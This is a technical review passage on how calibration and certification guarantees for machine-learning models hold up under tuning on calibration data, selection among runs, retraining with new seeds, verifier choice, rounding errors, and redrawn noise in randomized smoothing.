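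Differences between models can also depend on what the rule controls. Rahman and colleagues tested six language models that use software tools, with a 1% error budget for the most sensitive fields. A single threshold for all fields gave average error rates from 1.1% to 21.2%, depending on the model. Calibrating a separate threshold for each type of field narrowed the range to 0.0% to 0.3%. The paper reports only the lowest and highest values, so this comparison does not show which models did well.

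The dataset can matter as much as the model. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) describes a chain of three language models that judges which of two texts people would prefer and passes difficult cases to larger models. The experiment used 500 calibration examples, an allowed failure rate of δ = 10% and 1,000 random splits. With the same three models, measured agreement with human judges met the target in 94.8%, 92.7%, 79.2% and 51.6% of splits on four datasets. The last two figures are well below 90%, either because the method fails more often than allowed on those datasets or because the true agreement is so close to the target that noise in the test split makes many valid results look like failures.

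## Does tuning on the certification data, or picking the best split, break the guarantee?

Every guarantee described so far assumes that nobody used the calibration or certification data to choose what those data certify. Practitioners break this assumption by tuning a model's settings on the calibration split to avoid giving up data for a separate tuning split, by trying many thresholds, models or coverage targets and keeping the one that looks best, or by rerunning the whole pipeline until they get a favourable split. All of these void the formal guarantee, but the actual loss of coverage ranges from a few hundredths of a percentage point to more than 20 points.

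The ranking argument behind split conformal prediction requires a score that treats the new example and the calibration examples alike. Suppose an engineer adjusts the score until it is as low as possible on nine calibration images. The new image played no part in the adjustment, so its score tends to be higher than theirs and exceeds the threshold too often.

Error budgets have the same problem. If an engineer picks a threshold because few calibration errors happened to fall below it, the Clopper-Pearson bound tends to be too low.

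### Tuning settings on the calibration split

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction*, measured the effect of using the same data for tuning and calibration. They define the coverage gap as the absolute difference between the target and actual coverage. The tuning bias is the gap when the same data are used for both steps, minus the gap when tuning uses separate data. Because the gap is an absolute value, it does not show whether coverage is too low or too high.

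They first compared seven tuning methods on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with 1,000 calibration images and a 90% target. Five showed little bias, including two that tune a penalty on unlikely labels and one that chooses weights for combining three scores. The other two, vector scaling and a fine-tuning method called ConfTr, showed large bias.

Temperature scaling and vector scaling both rescale a classifier's outputs before they become probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the outputs by one number, while vector scaling multiplies and shifts each class's output separately, which takes 200 parameters on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet. ConfTr trains a whole layer of the network to make the prediction sets smaller. The table gives the bias with 2,500 calibration images for CIFAR-100 and 5,000 for ImageNet.

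| What was tuned on the calibration data | Bias on CIFAR-100 | Bias on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.14 points | 0.04 points |
| Vector scaling | 1.13 points | 6.63 points |
| ConfTr fine-tuning | 5.5 points | 21.3 points |
| ConfTr, with the order of labels kept fixed | 0.04 points | 0.02 points |

For temperature scaling, the bias is smaller than the ordinary variation between calibrations. With 2,500 examples, realized coverage has a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Setting aside half the data for tuning would remove a bias of 0.14 points but raise the standard deviation to 0.85. *SpeedCP* (2025), which tunes two settings by cross-validation on the calibration data, reports that reusing all the data gave about the same coverage and set sizes as a half-and-half split, with only a slight overestimation of coverage.

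The last row of the table shows that the number of parameters is only a rough guide to the bias. The bias depends on how freely the tuning can rearrange the calibration scores relative to new ones. If a transformation preserves the order of all scores, the threshold moves with them and coverage does not change. Zeng and colleagues prove that temperature scaling preserves this order when there are only two classes, so its bias is exactly zero in that case. The constraint on ConfTr is weaker, since it fixes only the order of the labels for each image, but it removed nearly all the bias.

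On ImageNet, Zeng and colleagues also varied the number of vector-scaling parameters and the amount of data, repeating each experiment 30 times. Raising the share of tuned parameters from 60% to 100% increased the bias by more than half. Increasing the calibration set from 6,000 to 10,000 images cut the bias by about half.

Their theory bounds the bias by the largest difference, over every possible setting and threshold, between the share of calibration scores below the threshold and the true share. Empirical-process theory, which studies how far sample frequencies can stray from true ones across many events at once, limits the average size of this difference. For N candidate settings and n calibration examples, the bias is at most

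√( ln(2N) / (2n) ) + 1 / √( 2n ln(2N) ).

The search could select any of about 300 values for the penalty setting. With 1,000 calibration images, that makes the bound on the bias 6.5 points, far above the bias Zeng and colleagues observed. Even with a single candidate, where the bias is zero because there is nothing to choose, the formula gives 4.5 points. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose.

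Their bound for d continuous parameters is proportional to √((d + 1)/n). The changes measured on ImageNet were steeper than this and would fit d/n better, which is consistent with an upper bound. More seriously, the proof wrongly assumes that d continuous parameters and a threshold can never separate more than d + 1 examples in every possible way. The score sin(λx) is a standard counterexample, because its single parameter λ can separate arbitrarily many suitably chosen points in every possible way. Vector scaling is a much better-behaved formula, so the general pattern probably holds, but this proof does not establish the rate.

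### Choosing among models, sets and targets

An engineer may calibrate several finished models on the same data and keep the one with the smallest prediction sets. Yang and Kuchibhotla (2021), in *Selection and Aggregation of Conformal Prediction Sets*, studied this shortcut and a safer version that selects the model on one part of the data and recalibrates it on another. Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, restate the coverage bound for the shortcut. With 100 models, 1,000 calibration examples and a 90% target, the bound guarantees only 83.9% coverage.

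Calibrating to a stricter error rate, in this case 3.9%, restores the 90% guarantee. With fewer than about 365 examples, the required rate would be negative, so the correction is impossible. Liang and colleagues found that the corrected sets were often extremely wide.

Their own method needs neither the correction nor a further split. It treats the choice of model as part of training and, as in full conformal prediction, includes the new example when making that choice. This restores the average guarantee for exchangeable data. The method assumes the models were already trained on other data.

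Choosing a different model for every input is riskier. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example. For each input, one of ten methods, picked at random, returns an empty set, and the other nine return every label. Each method therefore covers the true label 90% of the time, but always choosing the smallest set means choosing the empty one, so coverage is zero.

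They fix this by making the choice partly random, so that it depends only weakly on the set sizes. If each method has error rate α and no set's chance of selection exceeds e^η times a probability fixed in advance, the error rate after selection is at most α × e^η. With ten equally favoured methods, e^η = 2 means picking at random among the five smallest sets. Each method then has to run at a 5% error rate to guarantee 10% after selection. Always taking the smallest set corresponds to e^η = 10 and requires a 1% error rate from each method, which is the Bonferroni correction. Going from 5% to 1% raises the minimum calibration set from 19 examples to 99.

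Changing the coverage target after seeing the results also breaks the guarantee, for example when an engineer finds the prediction sets too large at 95% and settles for 90%. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) handles this with a confidence band that holds for all thresholds at once, so the engineer can pick any threshold and still have a valid lower limit on coverage. With 1,000 calibration examples and 90% confidence, a standard band of this kind lies 3.4 points below the observed coverage. For a target fixed in advance, the margin is 1.2 points.

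### Uncorrected threshold searches

The naive threshold rule in Zhou and Wang's experiments exceeded its budget in up to 73% of trials. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* proves a limit on how far this kind of threshold search can exceed the budget on average, provided the search uses a fixed grid whose strictest setting is always safe. With 100 grid points and 1,000 calibration examples, the average excess is at most 7.5 points.

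For systems that may abstain, the paper derives a limit from the stability of the search. Remove each example in turn, rerun the search, and record how many places the threshold moves in the ranking by confidence. If K is the largest move, the expected loss exceeds its limit by at most

2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1).

With n = 1,000, a 10% budget and an average K of 5, this is 0.9 points. The paper presents the figure as the excess error rate among answered inputs, but the loss in the proof is an average over all inputs, including unanswered ones, so the figure has to be divided by the answer rate. A system that answers 20% of inputs could therefore exceed its budget by 4.5 points. Users also have to estimate K by resampling their data, which makes the guarantee approximate.

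### What the remedies cost

Tuning on a separate split removes the problem entirely, because the choice then doesn't depend on the certification data. However, it leaves fewer examples for each task. Cutting the calibration set from 1,000 examples to 500 raises the standard deviation of realized coverage from 0.95 to 1.34 points, although the guarantee on average coverage still holds.

The tuning split also has to be large enough to find a good setting. *Decoupled Conformal Optimisation* (2026) gives a bound for a finite list of candidates. With 100 candidates, it requires 1,521 tuning examples to estimate all their error rates simultaneously to within five percentage points, with 90% confidence. A smaller tuning split may lead to a poor choice and needlessly large prediction sets, but it cannot invalidate a guarantee that comes from fresh calibration data.

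The correction in Learn then Test lets an engineer search and certify on the same data, provided they fix the list of candidates beforehand. Adding a candidate after looking at the results breaks the guarantee, even if the engineer then divides δ by the new number of candidates.

If no candidate passes, the engineer may want to design a better one. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) gives rules for this case. It covers filters that decide which documents people will review, for example in a lawsuit, and shows how to certify that a filter discards few relevant ones. It separates design labels, which anyone may inspect freely, from certification labels, which must stay unopened until the filter is final. Even learning that a filter failed reveals something about the certification labels, so a filter redesigned in response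 needs new ones. The old certification labels can join the design data.

The number of labels needed depends on how many filters the engineer compares. To certify with 95% confidence that at most 1% of discarded documents are relevant, one filter needs 299 labelled documents from the discarded pile, all of them irrelevant. For a fixed list of ten filters, the correction for multiple comparisons raises this to 528 per filter. Their basic version draws a separate sample for each filter, for a total of 5,280 labels. They also describe a design that uses one labelled sample for a whole sequence of filters.

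Using fresh labels keeps each round's guarantee valid, but the chance of at least one false certificate still grows with the number of rounds. If every round allows a 5% chance of a false certificate, ten rounds with bad filters produce at least one about 40% of the time. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari mention error spending, which divides the total δ among the rounds in advance. A simple scheme gives half of δ to the first round, a quarter to the second, and so on. The table compares minimum sample sizes for a 10% error budget and a total δ of 10%, assuming the system makes no errors.

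| Procedure | Certification examples needed |
|---|---|
| One threshold chosen on a separate tuning split | 22, plus the tuning split |
| Corrected search over 200 fixed thresholds | 73 |
| Five rounds of redesign with fresh labels | 29 + 36 + 42 + 49 + 55 = 211 |

Each round requires only about seven more examples than the one before. Most of the total data requirement comes from replacing the whole certification set every round.

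### Keeping the best of 20 calibrations

Choosing among runs can break a guarantee even if every run is done correctly. Suppose an engineer calibrates one fixed model on M independent datasets and keeps the run with the smallest prediction sets. With a fixed score, smaller sets mean a lower threshold, so that run also has the lowest realized coverage.

With 1,000 calibration examples and a 90% target, realized coverage follows the Beta(901, 100) distribution described earlier. If B(t) is the probability that a single calibration gives coverage below t, then all M calibrations give coverage of at least t with probability (1 − B(t))^M. The expected lowest coverage is the integral of this expression over t from 0 to 1.

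| Calibrations tried | Expected coverage of the one kept |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% |
| 5 | 88.9% |
| 10 | 88.5% |
| 20 | 88.2% |
| 100 | 87.5% |

For M = 20, the loss is about 1.9 standard deviations of realized coverage, or 1.8 percentage points. Roughly a third of such selections have coverage below 88%, compared with 2% of single calibrations. The loss grows slowly with M, approximately as √(2 ln M) standard deviations when M is very large.

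In *Replicable Conformal Prediction*, Papamichalis, Ruane and Papamichalis (2026) tested the effect of choosing among calibration runs, using synthetic data with 5,000 calibration examples per run. In each of 300 trials, they calibrated 20 times and kept the run with the lowest coverage. Average coverage was 0.892, as the beta formula predicts, compared with 0.900 for single calibrations. Only the choice among the 20 calibrations broke the guarantee, since each was valid by itself. With 1,000 examples per run, the drop in coverage would have been more than twice as large.

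A full rerun also produces a new model each time, so small sets may come from a better model instead of a low threshold, in which case the loss of coverage is smaller. If set size and realized coverage have a correlation of r across reruns, the expected loss is roughly r times the figure for a fixed model. The engineer can keep the better model and remove the loss by recalibrating it once on data not used in the selection.

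### One published split

Selective reporting can also exaggerate a result without changing the system. In the debate experiment, measured coverage for Chemistry should vary between splits with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Someone who ran 20 splits and reported only the highest coverage would typically get about 93%, although the method's average coverage is 90%.

Budget certificates are vulnerable in a different way, because an engineer can rerun the pipeline until it issues one. In the earlier example, a system with a 16% error rate and a 15% budget passed certification in 2.8% of runs. With new certification data each time, it has about an even chance of passing at least once in 25 attempts, and the certificate would look the same as one from a first attempt.

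Papamichalis and colleagues show that an auditor who knows how thresholds vary between honest calibrations can often detect selection by flagging unusually low ones. Flagging the lowest 5% of thresholds would catch 64% of best-of-20 selections, but would also wrongly accuse 5% of honest engineers. Flagging the lowest 15% would catch about 96%. Checking only whether an honest calibration could have produced the published threshold would catch none, because even a selected threshold comes from an honest calibration. Flagging low thresholds requires a large independent dataset from the same source and access to the model's scores. A reader who sees one split in a paper usually has neither, and even a suspiciously low threshold does not prove selection.

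An engineer can settle the question more directly by recording the random seed, the number of planned reruns and the rule for choosing among them before anyone opens the certification labels. Publishing a seed afterwards lets others reproduce the split, but it does not show how many other seeds the engineer tried. The same problem arises when an engineer picks the luckiest training seed for a robustness certificate, although a verifier's proof about that network stays true. Papamichalis and colleagues also propose a calibration method under which most redraws give the same threshold, so there is little to select from.

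If the record shows how many calibrations the engineer tried, correcting for the choice requires only slightly higher average coverage. With 1,000 examples, a single calibration needs an average coverage of 91.2% to guarantee 90% coverage with 90% confidence. If the engineer can choose freely among 20 calibrations, the required average rises to about 92.3%.

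## Does certified robustness repeat when a network is retrained?

A proof about the old network still holds after retraining, but the new network may be certified on more or fewer inputs. Papers on robust training report certified accuracy as the result of a training method, so readers expect to get about the same figure if they run the method again. In published reruns with new random seeds, the standard deviation of certified accuracy ranges from less than 0.1 to almost 29 percentage points. The low figures come from networks trained to be certifiable and the highest from networks with ordinary training.

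### Ten networks per dataset

Le and Cao trained ten small image classifiers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and ten to detect frost in NASA images of Mars. All 20 had the same four-layer design, and the ten for each dataset differed only in random seed. Training stopped once test accuracy reached 99.4% for MNIST or 84% for Mars. Le and Cao then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images at several values of ε, for up to five minutes per image. They counted every image whose predicted label the tool proved stable, even if that label was wrong.

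They also compared each network's results on the first 50 images with its results on the other 50. The table's last column is an estimate derived from these correlations, as explained below.

| Dataset | ε | Average share proved stable | Standard deviation across ten networks | Correlation between halves | Standard deviation due to seeds alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 | 0.99 | 22 |
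| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 0.99 | 29 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 0.97 | 20 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 0.83 | 5.7 |
| Mars | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 0.31 | 4.1 |
| Mars | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 | 0.46 | 5.0 |
| Mars | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 | 0.58 | 5.1 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 0.73 | 10.9 |

Ordinary accuracy varied far less, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 on Mars, partly because training stopped at a fixed accuracy. The spread in certified robustness was still very large, with the best and worst MNIST networks as much as 83 points apart.

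Le and Cao compared these spreads with the gains reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which gave a confidence interval. Each paper's largest gain was between 2.04 and 9.85 points. The largest standard deviation on each dataset exceeds all of these gains, so Le and Cao call the gains unconvincing.

The MNIST results support this comparison much better than the Mars results do. Based on a chi-square test, the MNIST spread almost certainly exceeds 9.85 points. For Mars, the p-value is 0.046 against the second-largest gain, 8.5 points, and 0.17 against the largest. Even these tests use the widest of the six Mars spreads. The other five, between 4.9 and 6.3 points, were smaller than five of the 11 gains.

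### Differences between seeds and noise from the test images

With only 100 test images, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 5 points in the results of ten equally robust networks, which is close to most of the Mars figures.

Le and Cao take the weak correlation between halves on Mars as a sign that a lucky seed may lose its advantage on new images. A simpler explanation is that the Mars networks differ less from one another, so noise from the small halves hides the differences. If the correlation between halves is r, a standard formula from the theory of test scores puts the share of variance due to lasting differences between networks at

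2r / (1 + r).

At ε = 0.0006, r is 0.31 and the seeds themselves account for 47% of the variance, which is a standard deviation of about 4 points instead of 5.9. On MNIST, they account for at least 98% of the variance.

Le and Cao doubt that more test data would reduce the variation. They are right for MNIST, where a network that does well on one half of the test set nearly always does well on the other. For the Mars dataset, more test images would remove much of the variation at most values of ε.

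These estimates are rough because they come from only ten networks. The 95% interval for the correlation of 0.31 runs from −0.40 to 0.79. The lower limit for the standard deviation of 28.9 points is about 20, so the MNIST spread would be large even if these ten seeds happened to vary more than usual.

### Why ordinary training gives such a wide spread

The differences between the MNIST networks look larger than they are because of the perturbation sizes tested. The average share of images proved stable falls from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at ε = 0.008, or about 30 points for each 0.001. A standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a difference of only about 0.001, or 14%, in the perturbation that a network tolerates. The spread would be small at a much smaller ε, where nearly every image would pass for every network, and at a much larger one, where nearly every image would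 fail.

Ordinary training also optimizes for correct labels on the training images, not directly for robustness at any particular ε. Networks that label those images equally well can have quite different safety margins around each one. The stopping rule may have widened the differences, since networks that were slower to reach the target accuracy were trained for longer.

Some of the spread may come from the verifier, because timeouts count as failures. Two equally robust networks can therefore get different results if one is harder to analyse.

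### Networks trained to be certifiable

Certified training directly optimizes a network's guaranteed robustness to perturbations of a chosen size ε. The simplest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), passes a range of values through the network instead of a single image. Suppose a tiny network computes 2 − max(0, a + b), where a and b each range from −1 to 1. Then a + b lies between −2 and 2, max(0, a + b) lies between 0 and 2, and the output lies between 0 and 2, so it can't be negative. IBP training uses such ranges to compute an upper limit on the loss over all permitted perturbations, then adjusts the weights to lower that limit.

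Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, compared IBP and five related methods in one code base. They trained every method with three seeds in each of five settings.

| Dataset | ε | Average certified accuracy, lowest to highest method | Standard deviation across seeds, lowest to highest method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.2–98.5% | 0.03–0.10 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 93.6–93.9% | 0.05–0.21 |
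| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 55.3–64.0% | 0.09–0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 32.5–35.3% | 0.18–0.62 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 19.9–27.5% | 0.19–0.42 |

On MNIST at ε = 0.3, no method had a standard deviation above 0.21 points. Le and Cao found a spread of 28.9 points at a perturbation less than one-fortieth as large. Three seeds are too few to estimate any one method's spread reliably, but all 30 standard deviations are below 0.7 points.

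These results weaken Le and Cao's argument against the 11 papers. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of one run, which is less than one point even for the most variable method in the table. A gain of 2 points or more would be hard to explain by seeds alone. But some of the 11 papers used other kinds of network, whose results may vary by a different amount between seeds.

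Le and Cao's advice to report uncertainty is still sound, because many differences between certified training methods are smaller than 2 points. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, STAPS ranks fifth of six methods in CTBENCH's main results, with 35.11%, but first in the three-seed averages, with 35.32%. Five of the six averages are within half a point of each other, so three seeds aren't enough to rank the methods.

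The main results are also slightly too favourable. They exceed the three-seed average in 23 of 30 comparisons, and by 0.13 points on average across all 30. Tuning probably explains this, since settings chosen for one run tend to suit that run's seed. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found the same effect in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* when they repeated IBP training with ten seeds. Their published MNIST results for two networks, 74% and 86.8%, were each the best of the ten, which they attribute to tuning the settings on that seed.

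Differences in code and settings can change certified accuracy far more than the seed does. For a smaller network on MNIST at ε = 0.3, IBP reached a certified accuracy of 92.9% with the code and settings from CTBENCH and 81.8% with those of an earlier research group. Someone who reimplements a method from its description could therefore miss the published figure by many times the spread between seeds.

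The set of certified images can change even when the total is stable. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the networks from all six training methods certified the same 4,311 of the 10,000 test images, and none of the networks certified another 2,350. Whether the remaining third got certificates depended on the method. Networks that differ only in seed probably agree more often, but the standard deviation of their certified accuracy doesn't measure how often they agree.

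### Verifiers and time limits

Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier. Mao and colleagues applied three verifiers to the same CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255. Two compute quick bounds, and the third, MN-BaB, continues with a slower search for up to 1,000 seconds per image. The last column gives the share of images that the network labelled correctly and for which an attack found no counterexample. True robust accuracy lies between the values in the last two columns.

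| Training method | Certified with IBP bounds | Certified with CROWN-IBP bounds | Certified with MN-BaB | No attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.2% | 54.6% | 56.0% | 56.1% |
| SABR | 12.1% | 44.8% | 63.6% | 65.6% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.6% | 23.3% | 64.4% | 67.7% |

The ranking of the training methods reverses between the weakest and strongest verifiers. If a paper uses a strong verifier on its own network and compares the result with an older one from a weak verifier, any improvement may come from the verifier rather than the training method.

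The best verifiers agree closely when the network is easy to certify. Two search-based tools, MN-BaB and OVAL, gave different verdicts on 15 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 2/255 and on 9 at 8/255, which is less variation than a new seed produces.

Even a strong verifier can fail on networks that were not trained for certification. Mao and colleagues also tested networks trained only to resist attacks. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, attacks failed on about 99% of images, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten within 1,000 seconds each. Le and Cao's networks had no robust training, so time limits may matter much more for them than for the CTBENCH networks.

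A time limit in seconds also makes the result depend on the computer. Le and Cao chose five minutes because α,β-CROWN had solved few additional problems after that point in the 2025 verification competition. They did not have the competition's graphics processor, so they used a quarter of a newer one with about the same theoretical speed. A faster machine might prove more images stable within the limit, even with the same networks.

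### Rounding errors and different hardware

Computers round after almost every calculation, so the order of operations can change a result. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because rounding removes the 1, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. Processors that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore produce slightly different outputs from the same network.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used rounding errors to find inputs that contradicted the proofs of two verifiers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved that even a verifier that handles exact arithmetic correctly can be wrong about the deployed network.

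Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that some counterexamples broke a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore scored the tools twice, once with an exact check and once with a tolerance of one millionth. The tolerance made more counterexamples valid, and under the competition's rules, a valid counterexample from one tool overrules another tool's proof.

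The tools had 62 incorrect results with the exact check and 495 with the tolerance. The whole increase came from 433 proofs that no longer counted as correct, 382 of them from one tool, SobolBox. α,β-CROWN had no incorrect results under either rule.

A tolerance can make a property false even when its exact form is true, so the organisers changed the rule again for 2026. As Ladner and colleagues explain, a counterexample now has to satisfy the input limits exactly, and the organisers run it in a fixed software environment. If its output breaks the property only within a tolerance of one ten-thousandth, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample can't be used to overrule another tool's proof. The scoring is therefore repeatable only in that environment.

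Le and Cao also cite a 3% rate of incorrect verdicts from *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025). That benchmark tested eight general-purpose programs that look for errors in C code, so it gives no error rate for specialised tools such as α,β-CROWN. It used 912 problems based on neural networks or parts of them. On average, the programs gave a correct verdict on 11% of the problems, an incorrect one on 3%, and an inconclusive result on the rest. Of the 225 incorrect verdicts, 215 were false alarms and 10 declared an unsafe program safe.

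Rounding is unlikely to explain Le and Cao's spread of 28.9 points, since it mostly affects inputs very close to the edge of a class. It is still a serious concern for anyone who relies on a single proof, especially if an attacker can choose the network or the input.

### Separating seed, data, test images and verifier

Le and Cao changed only the seed, and Mao and colleagues repeated each method with new seeds on the same standard datasets. Neither group drew new training splits, so we still don't know how much certified accuracy varies in a full rerun.

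To measure how much certified robustness varies with retraining, researchers could draw ten training splits from one pool and train five networks with different seeds on each. Differences between networks trained on the same split would show the effect of the seed. Differences between the ten split averages, beyond those expected from the seeds alone, would show the effect of the training data. Every network should get the same amount of training, because stopping at a target test accuracy makes training time vary and uses the test images for both stopping and evaluation.

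All 50 networks should be tested on the same images, none of which may appear in any training split. The sampling error of a certified accuracy near 50% is 5 percentage points with 100 images and 1.6 with 1,000. Results for each image would also show whether the same images are certified every time.

For each image, the researchers should record whether the verifier found a proof, found a counterexample or ran out of time. If the networks differ mainly in counterexamples, their robustness differs. If they differ mainly in timeouts, a longer time limit or a second verifier might remove much of the spread. Testing several values of ε would show whether a large spread means that the networks tolerate very different perturbation sizes or only that certified accuracy falls steeply near the chosen ε.

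The number of networks needed to compare two training methods depends on how much results vary between networks trained with the same method. With a standard deviation of 28.9 points, detecting a gain of 9.85 points with 80% probability takes about 135 networks per method. With a standard deviation of 0.4 points, typical of the CIFAR-10 results in CTBENCH, ten networks per method are enough to detect a gain of half a point.

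For small networks, the computing time is modest. Mao and colleagues needed about 77 minutes to train and certify one IBP network on MNIST at ε = 0.1, so 50 networks would take less than three days on a single graphics processor. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, one MTL-IBP network took 10 hours to train and 75 hours to certify. Fifty would take almost six months on one processor, or about five weeks with only 1,000 of the 10,000 test images certified.

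## Do sampling-based robustness certificates repeat when the noise is redrawn?

Randomized smoothing, unlike a verifier, draws fresh noise every time it certifies an image, so two runs on the same network and image can disagree. For most images the reported radius hardly changes, but an image for which two classes are nearly tied may get a certificate in one run and none in the next.

### The algorithm

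Cohen and colleagues certify an image in four steps:

1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. Classify 100 such noisy copies and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Classify n = 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get the candidate class.
3. Compute the Clopper-Pearson lower bound p on the true share of noisy copies that get this class, with an error chance of 0.1%.
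4. If p is above 1/2, report the class and the radius σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. If σ = 0.5 and the classifier assigns the candidate class to 90,000 of the 100,000 copies, p is 0.897 and the radius is 0.632. The radius limits the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

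The formula comes from the worst case among all classifiers that give the candidate class to a share p of the noisy copies. The worst-case classifier has a flat boundary between its two classes at a distance of σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from the image, and the majority changes only when the image crosses that boundary. Any other classifier with the same share tolerates at least as large a change.

### What a second run changes

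The table gives the expected results of rerunning this algorithm with σ = 0.5. The two middle columns differ in where the remaining votes go, which affects how often the first 100 copies give the wrong candidate.

| True share of the majority class | Runs that certify, other votes scattered | Runs that certify, one rival gets all other votes | Average reported radius | Standard deviation between runs |
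|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.3% | 12% | 6% | under 0.005 | – |
| 50.5% | 53% | 28% | under 0.005 | – |
| 51% | 99.9% | 58% | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| 55% | 100% | 84% | 0.057 | 0.002 |
| 60% | 100% | 98% | 0.120 | 0.002 |
| 90% | 100% | 100% | 0.632 | 0.003 |
| 99% | 100% | 100% | 1.145 | 0.005 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.906 | 0 |

With 100,000 copies, the result is in doubt only when the true share of agreeing copies falls within a narrow range. The lower bound exceeds 1/2 when at least about 50,490 copies agree, so a true share of 50.5% passes about half the time and a share of 51% nearly always passes.

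The choice of candidate class causes more failures. With a 55% majority and a single rival, the 100 selection copies favour the rival in about 16% of runs. The algorithm then tests a class with a true share of 45% and abstains. Cohen and colleagues observed that the remaining votes usually go to one rival, so the single-rival column is more realistic. A larger n does not help, but using 1,000 selection copies instead of 100 would raise the share of successful runs from 84% to 99.9%, with less than 1% more computation.

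The same doubt arises at any radius a user requires. An image counts towards certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 only if its reported radius is at least 0.5. Images whose true value of σ × Φ⁻¹(p) lies between about 0.503 and 0.512 will sometimes pass and sometimes fail when the noise is redrawn.

When the noise is redrawn, the total number of certified images is much steadier than the verdicts on individual images. If 100 images in a test set of 10,000 each had an independent 50% chance of being certified, and the other verdicts never changed, the total would have a standard deviation of five images, or 0.05 percentage points. Retraining the network usually changes the total by much more.

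A deployed system that only needs a label can use far fewer copies, and it abstains if the vote is too close. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet tests, their system abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Although a change within the certified radius cannot reverse the majority, an attacker can use one to bring the vote so close to a tie that the system keeps abstaining.

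### False certificates across a test set

With a 0.1% chance of error per image, a test set of 10,000 images can have up to ten radii that are too large, on average. Most will be only slightly too large, typically by about 0.001 for an image with a 90% majority and σ = 0.5. A rerun with new noise will almost certainly correct any particular error, but it may produce others.

Cohen and colleagues prove a correction for the whole test set. Let a be the error chance per image, m the number of test images and Y the number that the algorithm labels correctly and certifies. With probability at least 1 − ρ, the true certified accuracy on those images is at least

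(1 / (1 − a)) × ( Y/m − a − √( 2a(1 − a) ln(1/ρ) / m ) − ln(1/ρ) / (3m) ).

Cohen and colleagues measured their certified accuracy of 49% on 500 ImageNet images. With ρ = 0.1%, the correction lowers it to 48.0%. On 10,000 images, the correction would lower a certified accuracy of 60% only to 59.8%. They leave it out of their reported results because they consider it negligible, which is true for large test sets. With 500 images, the choice of test images matters more than the correction, because it alone gives a standard error of 2.2 points.

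Someone who needs all 10,000 certificates in a set to be true at once can divide the 0.1% failure probability by 10,000. This shrinks the radii surprisingly little. The radius for a 90% majority drops from 0.632 to about 0.627, and the largest possible radius drops from 1.91 to 1.80.

Keeping the largest radius from several runs makes a false certificate more likely. With 20 runs per image, the chance can be as high as 2%, instead of 0.1% for a single run.

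### Fewer samples, or a steadier network

Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, show that 10 to 100 times fewer copies commonly cost about 20% of the radius, at the same confidence. Their approximation for the expected radius with n copies is

σ × Φ⁻¹( p − z √( p(1 − p) / n ) ),

where p is now the true majority share and z is 3.09 for an error chance of 0.1%. For a 90% majority and σ = 0.5, going from 100,000 copies to 1,000 lowers the radius from 0.632 to about 0.565. The standard deviation between runs rises from 0.003 to 0.023, and the majority share at which certification becomes a coin flip rises from 50.5% to about 55%. False certificates do not become more likely, because the lower bound allows for the smaller sample.

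More copies only measure the majority share more precisely. A different base network can raise the share itself. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, average the outputs of several networks that differ only in their training seed. If the effects of the noise on two such networks have correlation ζ, averaging k networks multiplies the variance that the noise causes by

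(1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k.

With ζ = 0.5, an ensemble of five networks has 60% of the variance of a single network. In a simple model with two classes and normally distributed margins, the certified radius is inversely proportional to the standard deviation, so it would grow by 29%. Horváth and colleagues tested ensembles of 3 to 10 networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and measured average certified radii 5% to 21% larger than those of the best single member.

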